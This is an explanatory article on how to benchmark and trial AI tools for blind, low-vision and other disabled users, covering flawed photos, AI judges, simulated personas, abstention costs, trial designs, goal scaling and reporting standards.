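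The team searched 23,431 photos for single products that a sighted person could identify. They kept 729 clear photos and 1,130 with obvious flaws, mostly blur, rotation or framing that cut off part of the product. Four researchers spent more than three months reviewing and labelling the flawed photos. They then judged all 7,436 descriptions from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written which. Their agreement on a shared sample was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

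| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| One flaw only | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Blur hurt performance most overall, followed by framing and then rotation, although Molmo had the most trouble with rotation. Adding a second flaw usually hurt performance less than the first had. Small differences between photos could decide the result. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, sideways photo that cut off half of the "M". Three of them identified it in another photo that was just as blurred and sideways but showed the whole "M".

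The wrong answers often sounded as specific as the right ones. Gemini described the can of kidney beans as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, and Molmo called it turkey chili. All four models mistook a box of Sprite Zero for another brand, three of them for Pepsi.

Rounded labels alone made little difference to GPT-4.1, which identified 98.8% of products with such labels in clear photos. The model only had to identify the product, brand and variety, so this result doesn't show whether it could read all the small print on a pill bottle. Users also wanted expiry dates and ingredient lists, but the researchers left these out of the test because they could not reliably determine them from the photos.

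### Why discarding flawed photos inflates the score

Garg and colleagues point out that earlier studies often labelled flawed photos as "other", excluded them or left them for future work. GPT-4.1 would score 98.5% on a benchmark containing only the 729 clear photos and 84.1% on one containing all 1,859. Its everyday success rate may differ from both, because the researchers chose the photos and nobody knows whether flawed ones make up the same share of what people take at home. But its error rate was about 17 times as high on flawed photos as on clear ones, so even a modest share of flawed photos would produce most of a user's errors.

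Discarding flawed photos can also change which model scores higher. Molmo produced more correct descriptions than Llama on clear photos (633 to 628) but fewer on flawed ones (408 to 498). A developer choosing a freely available model for a blind person's phone might pick the wrong one if they tested only on clear photos.

Even this study left out some of the hardest cases. It excluded photos that most of the paid workers found unrecognisable, so it could not test whether a model would decline to describe them. On the other hand, it scored each photo separately, while a real user can take another. If the second photo is better, the user may get the right answer, though this takes longer.

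Some researchers think VizWiz photos make the test too hard. Kim, An and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* that low-resolution or degraded pictures do not reflect modern cameras, and they chose clear scenes for their own work. The objection is fair for grainy pictures from old phones, but a blind person with a better camera can still leave half the label out of the frame, and the people surveyed in 2025 still found taking photos difficult. A new set of photos from current phones, including the bad ones, would show how much has changed.

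The four models are no longer current, and newer ones would probably score higher on both the clear and the flawed photos. The gap between the two scores would have to be measured for each new model, since it can't be worked out from the clear-photo score alone.

### Beyond product photos

A broader test, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), surveyed 106 people and then tested 12 small, freely available vision-language models. It used VizWiz photos and videos of objects that blind and low-vision people had recorded. The models had more trouble with assistive objects than with general ones, and did worse in languages other than English. A single overall score would have hidden both weaknesses, which matter to a blind person who is looking for a cane or asking a question in Greek.

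The models scored 8% to 18% on questions that could not be answered from the photo. Telling them to abstain when unsure did not fully solve this, because some then abstained too often. A benchmark needs unanswerable questions to detect the first problem, but it also needs answerable ones, or a model could score well by never answering.

The top-scoring models in this evaluation were trained partly on VizWiz data. Even if that data excluded the test questions, it included similar photos and answers, so the models' lead might shrink on photos from a different app. Public test data lets anyone repeat the test, but developers can also train on it, so researchers need some photos that have not been used to train any model.

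### AI judges

Few teams can spend three months checking descriptions by hand, so many use an AI judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. Garg and colleagues decided against this because AI judges can be too lenient about small but important errors, such as naming Diet Coke instead of Coke Zero.

AI judges often agree with people in general tests. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four AI judges scored 250 replies and agreed closely with one another (0.87 out of 1). The study also found a correlation of 0.82 with human judgments. But the people rated how appropriate one AI judge's verdicts were, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had scored the replies themselves. The remaining disagreements came mostly from leniency or from matching keywords without considering the meaning.

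An AI judge's reliability also depends on what it has to decide. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of legal tasks, GPT-4o gave answers an average score of 6.29 out of ten, close to a human's 6.43. When it had to decide whether an answer was equivalent to the correct one, it agreed with the human on only 32 of 49 items (65%). After correction for chance, agreement was 0.38 out of 1. A close match between average scores therefore gives little assurance to someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

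Some AI judges evaluate image descriptions without seeing the image. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) checked two such judges against trained human annotators on matters such as stereotypes and abstention. A judge given only the text can detect a stereotype, but it cannot detect that a model misread a dose unless it is also given the correct one.

None of these three comparisons shows whether a judge agrees with disabled users. Kim and colleagues tried to build a judge that agrees with them about descriptions of streets and other scenes. They first asked six blind or low-vision people to rate descriptions for qualities such as whether they reduced fear and helped the listener act. The participants preferred a brief overview followed by details, with directions and distances in metres or steps. They found general warnings to watch out for cars of little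 use.

For the main dataset, 25 sighted people then scored the descriptions. Kim and colleagues concede that sighted people "cannot authentically evaluate subjective BLV experience", so they replaced the question about fear with checks for hazards and invented details. The resulting AI judge matched human scores better than existing judges, but most of those scores in this dataset came from sighted people. Sighted people can verify that a parked car is on the right, but they cannot tell from a written description whether a blind person could follow it while walking with a cane and listening to traffic.

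### Blindfolds and simulated users

Sighted people often stand in for blind ones in tests of whole systems too. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) found that only 16 of the 85 papers it assessed on this point (19%) included a test with at least one visually impaired person. Another five included tests with sighted people only, some of them blindfolded. According to *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), studies in that field often use their own authors, students or developers in place of disabled users.

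Blindfolded volunteers lack the skills that blind people develop. They may walk slowly and bump into things that an experienced cane user would avoid, which would make a navigation aid look more useful than it is. They may also struggle with fast synthetic speech that a blind person follows easily, which would make the same aid look less useful. Blindfolded volunteers can help find a loose wire or a crash before disabled people try a device, but their results don't show how much the device would help its intended users.

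A newer shortcut is to have a model play the disabled person. The researcher gives it a persona, a written description such as "You have low vision", and treats its answers as a participant's. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) compared such personas with published measurements of 56 readers with low vision. The models included Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each persona stated one reader's diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and letter-chart acuity (the smallest letter the reader can identify on an eye chart). The model had to copy sentences in smaller and smaller print and stop where that reader would.

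The three models mostly stopped reading at or near the acuity in the prompt, but real people's reading limits often differ from their acuity. Someone with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, may identify single letters but be unable to read a sentence of the same size. The models predicted that these readers could manage smaller print than they could. No persona was more accurate than assuming, without any AI, that each person's reading limit equals their letter-chart acuity.

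Chen also tested 14 models on naming objects in photos. At one level of blur, sighted people named 59% of the objects correctly, and Gemini named 61% when it received the blurred photos. When Gemini received clear photos and a persona with eyesight equivalent to that blur, it still named 98% to 99%. The persona's poor sight had no effect on recognition in any of the 14 models.

Blurring the test pictures is therefore more realistic than describing the blur, but it doesn't recreate an individual's sight. When Chen filtered the printed sentences to match each reader's acuity and contrast sensitivity, five of seven models came close to the readers' average limit, but the filtered test was less accurate for individual readers than the simple acuity rule. A study by Natalie and colleagues, cited by Chen, had GPT-4o imitate 40 people with low vision. Its agreement with them was 0.59 when it had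 information about their vision, no better than with a minimal prompt. Agreement rose to 0.70 when it also had one of the person's real answers, which a researcher would need to get by questioning that person.

### Do chatbot answers take disability into account?

Some benchmarks measure whether a chatbot's general advice takes disabled people into account. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible, and counted how many of nine kinds of disability each answer mentioned. The best model, GPT-4.1, mentioned 64% of the nine kinds on average, and the worst, a small Qwen model, mentioned 44%.

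GPT-4.1 mentioned vision in 91% of its answers and mobility in 89%, but speech in only 26% and genetic or developmental conditions such as Down syndrome in 40%. It rarely went into detail. About a third of its answers gave several specific suggestions about vision, but only 3% did so for speech and none did for genetic or developmental conditions. A manager who followed its advice might install screen readers and ramps but forget the employee who needs extra time to speak using an AAC device. Prompts that asked for inclusive advice raised the share of disabilities mentioned by only 3 to 5 percentage points in four mid-sized models.

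The audit shows which groups the chatbots tend to overlook, but not whether their advice is good. A model with only 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 58%, ahead of a related model with 8 billion and a Qwen model with 72 billion, which suggests that naming many disabilities doesn't take much ability. GPT-4.1 also wrote the first draft of the questions and acted as the main judge, so its narrow first place is not very informative. A second AI judge mostly agreed with GPT-4.1 (chance-corrected agreement was 0.71 on which disabilities an answer mentioned and 0.63 on the level of detail). Dash and colleagues did not ask disabled people to judge the answers.

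The audit also covers different questions from those disabled users usually ask a chatbot. Someone who asks how to enlarge the text in an email program needs one set of instructions that works, and mentioning eight other disabilities would only make the answer longer.

### Counting abstentions and the cost of errors

Dash and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of disabilities mentioned, but in tests of question answering it usually means the share of questions that a system answers. The error rate among answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. A fair comparison needs both the share of questions answered and the error rate, because a system can lower its error rate by answering only the easiest questions.

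Suppose two systems receive the same 100 answerable questions. System A answers them all and gets 10 wrong. System B answers 80, gets 2 of those wrong and doesn't answer the other 20.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% |
| Error rate among answers | 10% | 2.5% |
| Correct answers out of 100 questions | 90 | 78 |
| Cost if an error costs 10 and an abstention 1 | 100 | 40 |
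| Cost if an error costs 1 and an abstention 1 | 10 | 22 |

An ordinary accuracy score would rank A above B, by 90 to 78. That ranking is reasonable for questions about the colour of socks, where a wrong answer is about as annoying as no answer. For questions about medicine, a wrong answer may be ten times as bad as having to ask someone else, which would make B a much better choice.

If an abstention has a penalty of 1 and an error has a penalty of *c*, A's total penalty is 10*c* and B's is 20 + 2*c*. These are equal when 8*c* = 20, so *c* = 2.5. B makes eight fewer errors than A but abstains 20 more times, so it ranks higher only if an error is more than 2.5 times as bad as an abstention.

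This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. Suppose nine of A's ten errors are wrong colours, with a penalty of 1 each, and the tenth is a wrong dose, with a penalty of 10. A's total penalty is 19. If both of B's errors are wrong doses, B's total is 40, with 20 for the errors and 20 for the abstentions. A would then be the better choice despite making five times as many errors. To calculate these totals, researchers have to record what each error was about as well as the number of errors.

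The people who will use the system should set the penalties for errors and abstentions. An abstention does little harm when a sighted partner is in the next room, but a lot when the alternative is showing a private letter to a stranger. An error does more harm when the user is unlikely to notice it. People will disagree about the exact numbers, so a study could show the result for a range of penalties and state where the ranking changes. In the example, users who set the error penalty above 2.5 would choose B, so they wouldn't need to agree on whether it was 5 or 50.

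A reply can also combine a partial answer with an abstention. Garg and colleagues found many descriptions that were partly right, and suggest that a model should withhold only the uncertain parts. For the blurred can, the reply could be "This is a can of Great Value food, but the variety is unreadable." The user would then know what to look for in the next photo. A scoring rule that credits only complete descriptions would give this reply no credit, and might encourage developers to train the model to guess.

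### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark for disabled users should give separate results for the conditions they face, such as clear and flawed photos, and for combinations of flaws. Benchmarks for other tools should do the same, because a computer-use agent's success rate with a mouse is a poor guide to how it will do with only a keyboard or a magnified screen. Each result should include the number of test items. GPT-4.1 identified 43 of the 75 products (57%) in photos that were both blurred and rotated, but with so few photos its true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 68%.

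Researchers should also report results separately for different groups of users, including blind people and people with low vision, because an average across the two might describe neither group. This requires a dataset that records which group each photo or question came from, so researchers have to ask for that information, with consent, when they collect the data.

For each condition and group, the report should state how many questions the system answered, how many of those answers were wrong and how serious the errors were. It should count abstentions separately for questions the system could have answered from the photo and questions it could not, since abstaining is a failure only in the first case.

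## How can a study measure benefit fairly?

A fair study compares a tool with what its users would otherwise use. It measures whether people completed tasks correctly as well as whether they liked the tool, and it reports how many were worse off with it. Few studies of assistive AI do all of this. Many are short tests with about a dozen people, who are often younger and better with technology than most of the intended users.

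### Compared with what?

Suppose a new app reads 80 out of 100 food labels correctly for a group of blind people. Whether that is a good result depends on the comparator, meaning what the researchers test the app against. The figures below are invented.

| Comparator | Labels read correctly | Result for the new app | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5 | 75 more | Whether to offer the app to someone who has nothing |
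| The app people already use | 74 | 6 more | Whether to switch apps |
| A sighted volunteer on a video call | 97 | 17 fewer | Whether a charity can replace its volunteers |

An advertiser would probably quote the 75. A blind person who already has a reading app needs the 6, and a charity thinking of closing its helpline needs the 17. Comparing an app with no help is realistic in places where few people have any assistive product, but elsewhere it mostly shows that the app is better than guessing. The volunteer's higher score doesn't make a volunteer the better choice for every user, because people may wait longer for a volunteer or be unwilling to show one a bank letter. A study should record waiting times and whether users are willing to share such documents.

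Real results also depend on what the AI is compared with. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) describes a general test of AI guidance for physical tasks such as applying a tourniquet. People trying a task for the first time succeeded 70% of the time with AI guidance, 29% with paper instructions and 20% with no guidance. Paper instructions were only slightly better than no guidance, so they were much easier to beat than an experienced instructor would have been.

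"Existing tools" can also include different kinds of tools within one study. When Chen and colleagues compared AskEase with people's usual tools, three participants used search engines, eight used chatbots and one used a coding agent. Since the chatbots often gave mouse instructions, a stronger comparison would use the same chatbot with a standing instruction to give only keyboard steps. This would show how much of the benefit came from AskEase's design and how much from telling the model about the screen reader.

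Researchers often choose a comparison that is easy to beat. *Methodological approaches and author-reported limitations in evaluation studies of digital health technologies*, a review covering cancer, diabetes and heart disease, includes 36 two-group randomised trials of digital treatments. Of these, 25 compared the treatment with usual care, six with a waiting list and only five with another active treatment. "Usual care" can range from a weekly appointment to a leaflet, depending on where people live. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of expert recommendations from stroke research, therefore recommends that researchers report both what they planned for the comparison group and what it actually received.

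### What the usual measures miss

Researchers can measure benefit in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the person got the right result | Effort, and help from other people |
| Time | How long the task took | Fast but wrong results |
| NASA Task Load Index | Ratings of mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration | Errors the person did not notice |
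| System Usability Scale | Agreement with ten statements about how usable a system seems | Accuracy, and whether the tool is useful |
| QUEST | Satisfaction with an assistive device and the services that come with it | Whether daily life has changed |
| PIADS | How a device affects someone's sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem | Whether the person completes more tasks |
| Continued use | Whether people still use the tool after weeks or months | Whether they had any alternative |

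Even task success depends on how researchers define it. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people followed AI-rewritten instructions to assemble, operate and repair household products. The researchers counted the steps each person completed correctly without human help, and treated every step after an error as wrong. By this standard, accuracy stayed below 50%. The rule makes sense for assembly, where one misplaced part can spoil every later step. But someone whose only mistake is at step 3 of 10 scores 20% under this rule and 90% if each step counts separately.

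The same study shows why time is a poor measure of how much help people needed. Human intervention took up only about 4% of task time, but a person might never finish a task if a helper didn't spend a few seconds pointing out the right screw.

Average completion time is also misleading if researchers count only successful attempts. A tool that fails at every difficult task would then look fast, because only its easy tasks would count. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the success rate alongside the time.

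The NASA Task Load Index and the System Usability Scale make it easier to compare studies, but both measure users' perceptions. Quesenbery (2015), in *System Usability Scale with Blind/VI users*, attributes the usability scale's value to its long use and to validation by several researchers. Its scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that a tool works 70% of the time. The scale alternates between positive and negative statements, so people have to reverse their answers from one to the next, which can confuse those with cognitive difficulties.

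Many researchers write their own questions instead of using a standardised usability questionnaire. *Review of Quantitative Empirical Evaluations of Technology for People with Visual Impairments* (Brulé, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2020) covers 243 evaluations published since 1988, and only 23 of them used a standardised questionnaire.

### Why people praise tools that fail them

Satisfaction can stay high when accuracy is low because people don't rate a tool lower for errors they never notice. They may also be comparing the tool with having no help, or being polite to the researcher who built it.

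*Usage of Subjective Scales in Accessibility Research* (Trewin, Marques and Guerreiro, 2015) found that participants in accessibility studies who were not anonymous gave higher ratings than people in typical usability studies, especially to a newly proposed tool. In a subsequent experiment, visually impaired people and students rated two telephone information systems, one easier to use than the other. The visually impaired group's ratings reflected the usability problems less than the students' ratings did, and matched their performance less closely. The experiment could not establish that this group consistently gave higher ratings, because so many scores were near the top of the scale.

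Very lopsided ratings are a reason to check who gave them. In the test of the phone assistant *Insight*, 92% of participants found it easy to use, while 8% found TalkBack, Android's screen reader, easy to use. People who had used TalkBack for years would probably not find it that difficult, so these testers may not have been blind.

Anonymous questionnaires, or an interviewer who did not build the tool, may reduce participants' bias toward praising the researchers' tool. Researchers can also avoid revealing which of two tools is theirs. But interviews with 27 accessibility researchers in *Accept or Address?* revealed a tension between correcting for this bias and accepting it as part of the research. Discounting disabled people's praise would also be a mistake, since a tool may matter to them for reasons that task times don't capture. Researchers can keep the ratings as evidence of how people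 feel and measure accuracy separately.

Ratings can also fall once people take a tool home. For *The Usefulness of a Wearable Electronic Vision Enhancement System* (2025), Miller, Crossland and colleagues lent electronic glasses to 34 British adults with macular degeneration, whose average age was 80. The glasses magnify a live camera picture but do not describe it. When the researchers delivered the glasses, 25 people said they would be willing to buy a pair, but six weeks later only 8 said so. The median price people would pay fell from £300 to nothing, while the glasses cost £3,999 in shops.

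With the glasses, people reported somewhat less difficulty with everyday visual tasks, and 15 of the 18 who compared ways of recognising a face across a room rated the glasses better than their best alternative. Yet hardly anyone preferred them for any task, and quality of life did not measurably change. *The Effectiveness of Assistive Technologies for Older Adults* describes a similar outcome in an earlier trial, where portable electronic magnifiers improved near vision but people used their ordinary optical magnifiers more often.

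A single laboratory session would have missed all this. Of the 102 evaluations whose length Brulé and colleagues could determine, only four lasted more than four days. Even in a longer study, people may keep using a poor tool because they have nothing else, so researchers should ask why they continued or stopped.

### Scoring goals that differ from person to person

One person may want a reminder app for taking tablets and another for remembering birthdays. On a standard questionnaire, both answer the same questions, many of which will be irrelevant to one of them. Goal attainment scaling, which VOICE-COG used, scores each person on their own goals instead.

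Suppose a man with memory problems takes his evening tablets on about 10 of 28 evenings without being reminded by his daughter. Before he tries an app, he and a therapist agree on five levels:

| Score | Meaning | Evenings out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Much less than expected | 0–7 |
| −1 | Less than expected (his starting level) | 8–12 |
| 0 | Expected | 13–17 |
| +1 | More than expected | 18–22 |
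| +2 | Much more than expected | 23–28 |

If he takes the tablets on 20 evenings, he scores +1. Turner Stokes (2017), in *Goal Attainment Scaling*, a practical guide, gives the usual formula for combining several goals:

T = 50 + 10Σ*wx* / √(0.7Σ*w*² + 0.3(Σ*w*)²)

Here *x* is the score for each goal and *w* is its weight, which is larger for more important goals. The symbol Σ means the sum over all goals. The 0.3 is an assumed correlation between a person's goals, and the 0.7 is 1 − 0.3.

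If the man scores +1, +1 and 0 on three equally important goals, each with a weight of 1, the sum of *wx* is 2, the sum of *w*² is 3, and the square of the summed weights is 9. The formula gives 50 + 20/√(2.1 + 2.7), which is about 59. Someone who reaches every goal exactly as expected gets 50. If the third goal had a weight of 3 because it mattered most to him, his score would fall to about 55.

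### Can a score depend on how someone set the goal?

The most serious objection is that an easy goal produces a high score. If the man's therapist had expected him to manage 18 to 22 evenings, his 20 evenings would have earned 0 instead of +1, even though the app would have helped him just as much. According to Turner Stokes, unbiased goals should produce an average of 50 across a group, so an average of 65 may mean the goals were too easy rather than that the tool was excellent.

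The number of goals also affects the overall score. Scoring +1 on a single goal gives 60, while scoring +1 on each of five equally weighted goals gives about 65. Researchers also disagree about how to score the starting level. *Individualized Remotely Supervised Motor Activity Programs Promote Rehabilitation Goal Achievement*, a study of people with Rett syndrome, counted it as −1, which left room to record a decline. *Effectiveness of Family–Professional Collaboration on Functional Goals Achievement*, a trial with children who have cerebral palsy, counted it as −2. A person who makes no progress on three equally weighted goals would get 36 under the first rule and 23 under the second, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

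Another criticism, listed in *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling*, is that the steps between levels may not be equal. Going from −1 to 0 might take one extra phone call, while going from 0 to +1 might take months of practice, but the formula counts each as one point.

These problems matter less in a randomised comparison. Kiresuk and Sherman introduced the method in *Goal Attainment Scaling*, where they proposed writing the scales before treatment and then assigning patients to treatments at random. If both groups have equally easy goals, both will score too high, but the difference between them will still be informative unless many people reach the maximum. In the trial described in *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease*, trained staff helped each participant set one goal before anyone learned which group the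 participant was in. The VOICE-COG trial could not make this comparison because its control group set no goals.

Where possible, someone who doesn't know which group each person was in should score the results. The study should also publish the share of goals at each level alongside the T-score. Personal goals can't cover everything. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* gives the example of freedom from abuse, which a service must ensure whether or not anyone names it as a goal. The same applies to safety from wrong medicine doses.

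### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so the groups should be similar at the start apart from random differences. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial with 495 people in England who had dementia or suspected dementia. One group could receive a full range of devices, such as reminders, sensors and monitored alarms, while the other could receive only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. These devices were not AI, but the same test would apply to AI tools for living at home.

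The main outcome was how long people stayed out of a care home. The people who received the full package happened to be less impaired at the start. After the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated reduction in the rate of moving into care was 16%, and the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 37% reduction to a 12% increase. Without the adjustment, the estimated reduction was 25%, just short of statistical significance.

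If chance can produce such an imbalance between groups of nearly 250, it can easily do so between groups of 15. The researchers calculated that they needed about 500 people to detect a fall in care home admissions from 50% to 35%. A developer with 30 volunteers cannot reliably detect a fall like that, but could measure something that happens more often, such as missed tablets.

The trial also tested the service as English councils delivered it, and the devices installed often did not match what the assessment had recommended. The result therefore shows what a council could expect if it bought the same service, but not what a well-matched set of devices could achieve.

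### Crossover trials

In a crossover trial, each person uses both options in random order. This suits small, varied groups because each person is compared with themselves, so large differences in sight between participants matter less. Miller and colleagues used this design, giving half of the participants the electronic glasses for the first six weeks and the other half for the second six weeks. Everyone kept their existing aids throughout. The researchers also phoned people during the weeks without the glasses, so that extra attention could not explain a difference.

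Because people kept their old aids, the trial tested whether the glasses were worth adding. It could not show what would happen if a clinic supplied the glasses instead of magnifiers.

A crossover works only if the effect of the tool ends when the person stops using it. That is a reasonable assumption for glasses but not for a tool that teaches. In the test of AI guidance for physical tasks, people without guidance succeeded 20% of the time on their first attempt, but 67% of the time if they had already done the task with AI. In a crossover, much of what they had learnt from the AI would have counted towards the results of the unaided condition. Using a separate group for each condition avoids this problem.

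### Single-case experiments

When a group is too small or too varied even for a crossover, researchers can use a single-case experiment, which measures the same person many times before and after they get the tool. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* (Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff, 2013) recommends such experiments for early tests of new technology. Unlike in an ordinary case report, the researcher controls when the person gets the tool and takes enough measurements to see whether they were already improving.

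In one study design, researchers give a person the tool, take it away and give it back. If a woman misses fewer appointments each time she has a reminder app and more each time she loses it, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. However, it would be cruel to take away a communication aid that someone relies on, and the design can't test teaching because researchers can't remove what a person has learned.

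Another version, the multiple-baseline design, staggers when people receive the tool. Suppose five people receive it on different dates, in random order. If each person improves only after their own start date, a change in the weather or a new support worker is unlikely to be the cause. There are 120 possible orders, so improvements unrelated to the tool would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the order in which people received it.

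*Enhancing Joint Attention Skills in Children on the Autism Spectrum* introduced augmented reality activities to six autistic children in three pairs, starting each pair at a different time. The staggered starts helped separate the effect of the activities from the children's normal development and their growing familiarity with the researcher. The design can also be used with larger groups. The plan for *Reading intervention for students with intellectual disabilities without functional speech* divides 40 AAC users among four randomised starting points, with two to five assessments before teaching begins and 18 during it.

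A convincing result for six people doesn't show how many others would benefit. Researchers have to repeat the experiment with different people, and they should publish the cases where the tool did nothing.

### Who takes part and who leaves

Volunteers for technology studies tend to be good with technology. *AIDEN* (2025) tested an AI assistant for visually impaired people and recruited only participants with at least intermediate technical skills. This is sensible in a first pilot because it tests the assistant rather than people's ability to use a touchscreen, but the results don't apply to someone who has just lost their sight and never used a screen reader. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) recruited disabled AI users through organisations, mailing lists and online groups, and several of the participants worked in software or assistive technology.

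Vision studies often recruit participants who are younger than most visually impaired people. In the evaluations that Brulé and colleagues reviewed, the median age of visually impaired participants was about 38, although 65% of visually impaired people worldwide are over 50. Only 6 of the 243 evaluations reported whether participants had another impairment, such as hearing loss. Recruiting through a low vision clinic, as Miller and colleagues did, reaches older people, but the eight people who left that study after the first demonstration were 86 on average, six years older than those who stayed.

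Participants also avoid tasks they expect a tool to fail at, as some OLLA users did, so a success rate based only on attempted tasks is too high. A study can combine free use with a fixed list of tasks that everyone tries. It can also ask people to note what they did without the tool and why.

Dropouts have a similar effect. *Clinical, Physiological, and Functional Benefits of Home-based Telerehabilitation* describes a trial of magnifier training in which 61 people started and 47 finished. The reported improvement in reading came from those 47. Suppose 30 people start using an app, 20 finish the study and 15 of those benefit. The success rate is 75% among those who finished. Among everyone who started, it could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the ten dropouts benefited, to 83%, if all of them did.

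*Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health* recommends estimating the missing results statistically instead of ignoring the people who left or assuming that they all failed. These estimates can still be wrong if people left because the tool did not work for them. Publishing the range from 50% to 83% shows readers how much the result depends on the missing people.

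### When carers answer the questions or do the work

Researchers often ask a relative or carer to answer for someone who has difficulty with a questionnaire, but their answers may differ from the person's own. In the trial by Howard and colleagues, people with dementia who had the full package rated their own health-related quality of life lower than the comparison group rated theirs. The difference was equivalent to about 38 days in full health over two years. Ratings by people who answered on their behalf showed no significant difference between the groups.

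It isn't clear that the devices caused the lower ratings, because the groups did not differ significantly in how much their ratings changed since the start. But the researchers would have missed the lower ratings if they had asked only the relatives. Relatives may not know how it feels to live with an alarm, and a person with dementia may forget a bad week, so studies should report both sets of answers separately. They should also offer the user an easier way to respond, such as pictures or a choice between two options, before turning to a carer.

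Carers may also do some of the work that a study attributes to the tool. *Emerging digital technologies to improve health outcomes in people with intellectual disability* (Michalski, Loetscher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of games, apps and virtual reality. In 34 of them, users needed active support from staff, relatives or other helpers. If a tool saves its user 10 minutes a day but takes 15 minutes of a carer's time, it adds to their combined work. It may still be worthwhile if the user values doing the task, but the people involved can judge that only if the study measures both people's time.

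In *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being*, Davies, Brini and colleagues (2020) separately measured the effect of the English dementia technology on carers. Burden, anxiety and depression did not differ between the groups during the first 24 weeks. The researchers did not analyse later results because data were missing for about half the carers by week 104. A burden questionnaire also doesn't measure how carers spend their time, so a study of an AI tool should ask them to record the minutes they spend setting it up, charging it, checking its output and fixing its mistakes.

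### When the model changes during the study

A company may replace the model behind an app halfway through a 12-week trial. If accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, the average of 80% describes neither version. In a crossover trial, the people who use the app in the second half would get the better model, so the order of use would affect the result.

Researchers can use a fixed version of the app, if the supplier offers one, so that it doesn't change during the study. Otherwise they can run the same set of test photos through the app every week, record the date of any change in its output, and analyse the periods before and after it separately. Fixing the version makes the results easier to interpret but means participants may be testing a model the public no longer uses.

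Old results can still be useful after the technology changes. Many of the studies that Michalski and colleagues reviewed used the Nintendo Wii or Xbox Kinect, both now discontinued. They argue that the findings may carry over to newer devices that work in the same way, for example by tracking the player's movements. A finding that people can compare only three products by ear should still hold when a newer model reads out the list, but the old model's error rate probably won't.

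### When the average hides people who lose

Suppose 100 people try a tool that saves 80 of them 10 minutes a day and slows the other 20 down by 15 minutes a day. The total gain is 800 − 300 = 500 minutes a day, so the mean gain is 5 minutes, although nobody gained that amount. The median, the value for the person in the middle, is a gain of 10 minutes and doesn't show that 20 people lost time.

The 20 may have something in common. Perhaps they all use magnification and the tool keeps moving the part of the screen they are looking at. If they can return to their old method, the mean gain across the 100 people rises to 8 minutes, because the 80 keep their savings and the others lose nothing. If an employer makes everyone switch, the 20 lose 15 minutes every working day. An employer who sees only the mean in a study has no reason from it to keep the old method available.

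An ordinary randomised trial cannot identify which people did worse because of the tool, since nobody knows how each person would have done in the other group. A crossover trial can, because it tests each person both with and without the tool, but researchers need to measure each person several times under each condition. Otherwise, someone may seem to have been slowed by the tool when they were just tired that day. Researchers should also decide in advance which groups to examine, because if they search through enough small groups, they will nearly always find one that seems to have done worse with the tool.

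### Disabled people as researchers

Disabled people know which errors matter and what they would use instead of the tool, so they should help choose the questions, comparators and outcomes before a study begins. This is still uncommon in some fields. Only 8 of the 36 studies in the review by Michalski and colleagues reported involving people with intellectual disability in developing or delivering the technology. The English dementia trial worked with current and former family carers, whose priorities may differ from those of people with dementia. For example, a carer may mainly want to prevent falls, while the person with dementia wants to go out alone.

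A study also has to be practical to take part in. The interviewers for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* offered live captions, breaks, split sessions and the option of typing answers. Some people could not have given their views without these accommodations.

Some researchers object that involving users doesn't make a test valid, and the evidence supports them. People with sight loss helped choose the glasses that Miller and colleagues tested, yet most participants did not want to keep them. VOICE-COG was also co-designed, and its usability score was only marginal. A few advisers cannot represent everyone with their condition. People who have spent years improving a tool may also judge it generously, so the AIDEN team tested its assistant on people who had not helped develop it.

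The disabled people who advise on a study should be different from those who test the tool. Advisers can decide what counts as a benefit and how serious each kind of error is. Without their advice, even a carefully randomised trial may measure something that no user cares about. Other disabled people can then test the tool. Both independent participants and a fair comparator are needed to tell whether the advisers' preferred tool works.

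### A reporting checklist

A report on an assistive AI tool should state:

- **Participants:** how many took part, their ages, disabilities and experience with technology, and how the researchers found them. Give separate results for blind people and people with low vision.
- **Tool:** the model and version, the dates of use, and any changes during the study.
- **Comparator:** what people used instead, how much training and support they had with each option, and which decision the comparison is meant to inform.
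- **Tasks:** who chose them, and which ones people avoided or did another way.
- **Results:** success, time and effort, with wrong answers, abstentions and undetected errors counted separately and serious errors listed.
- **Goals:** who set them and when, how the study scored the starting level, and how many goals ended at each level.
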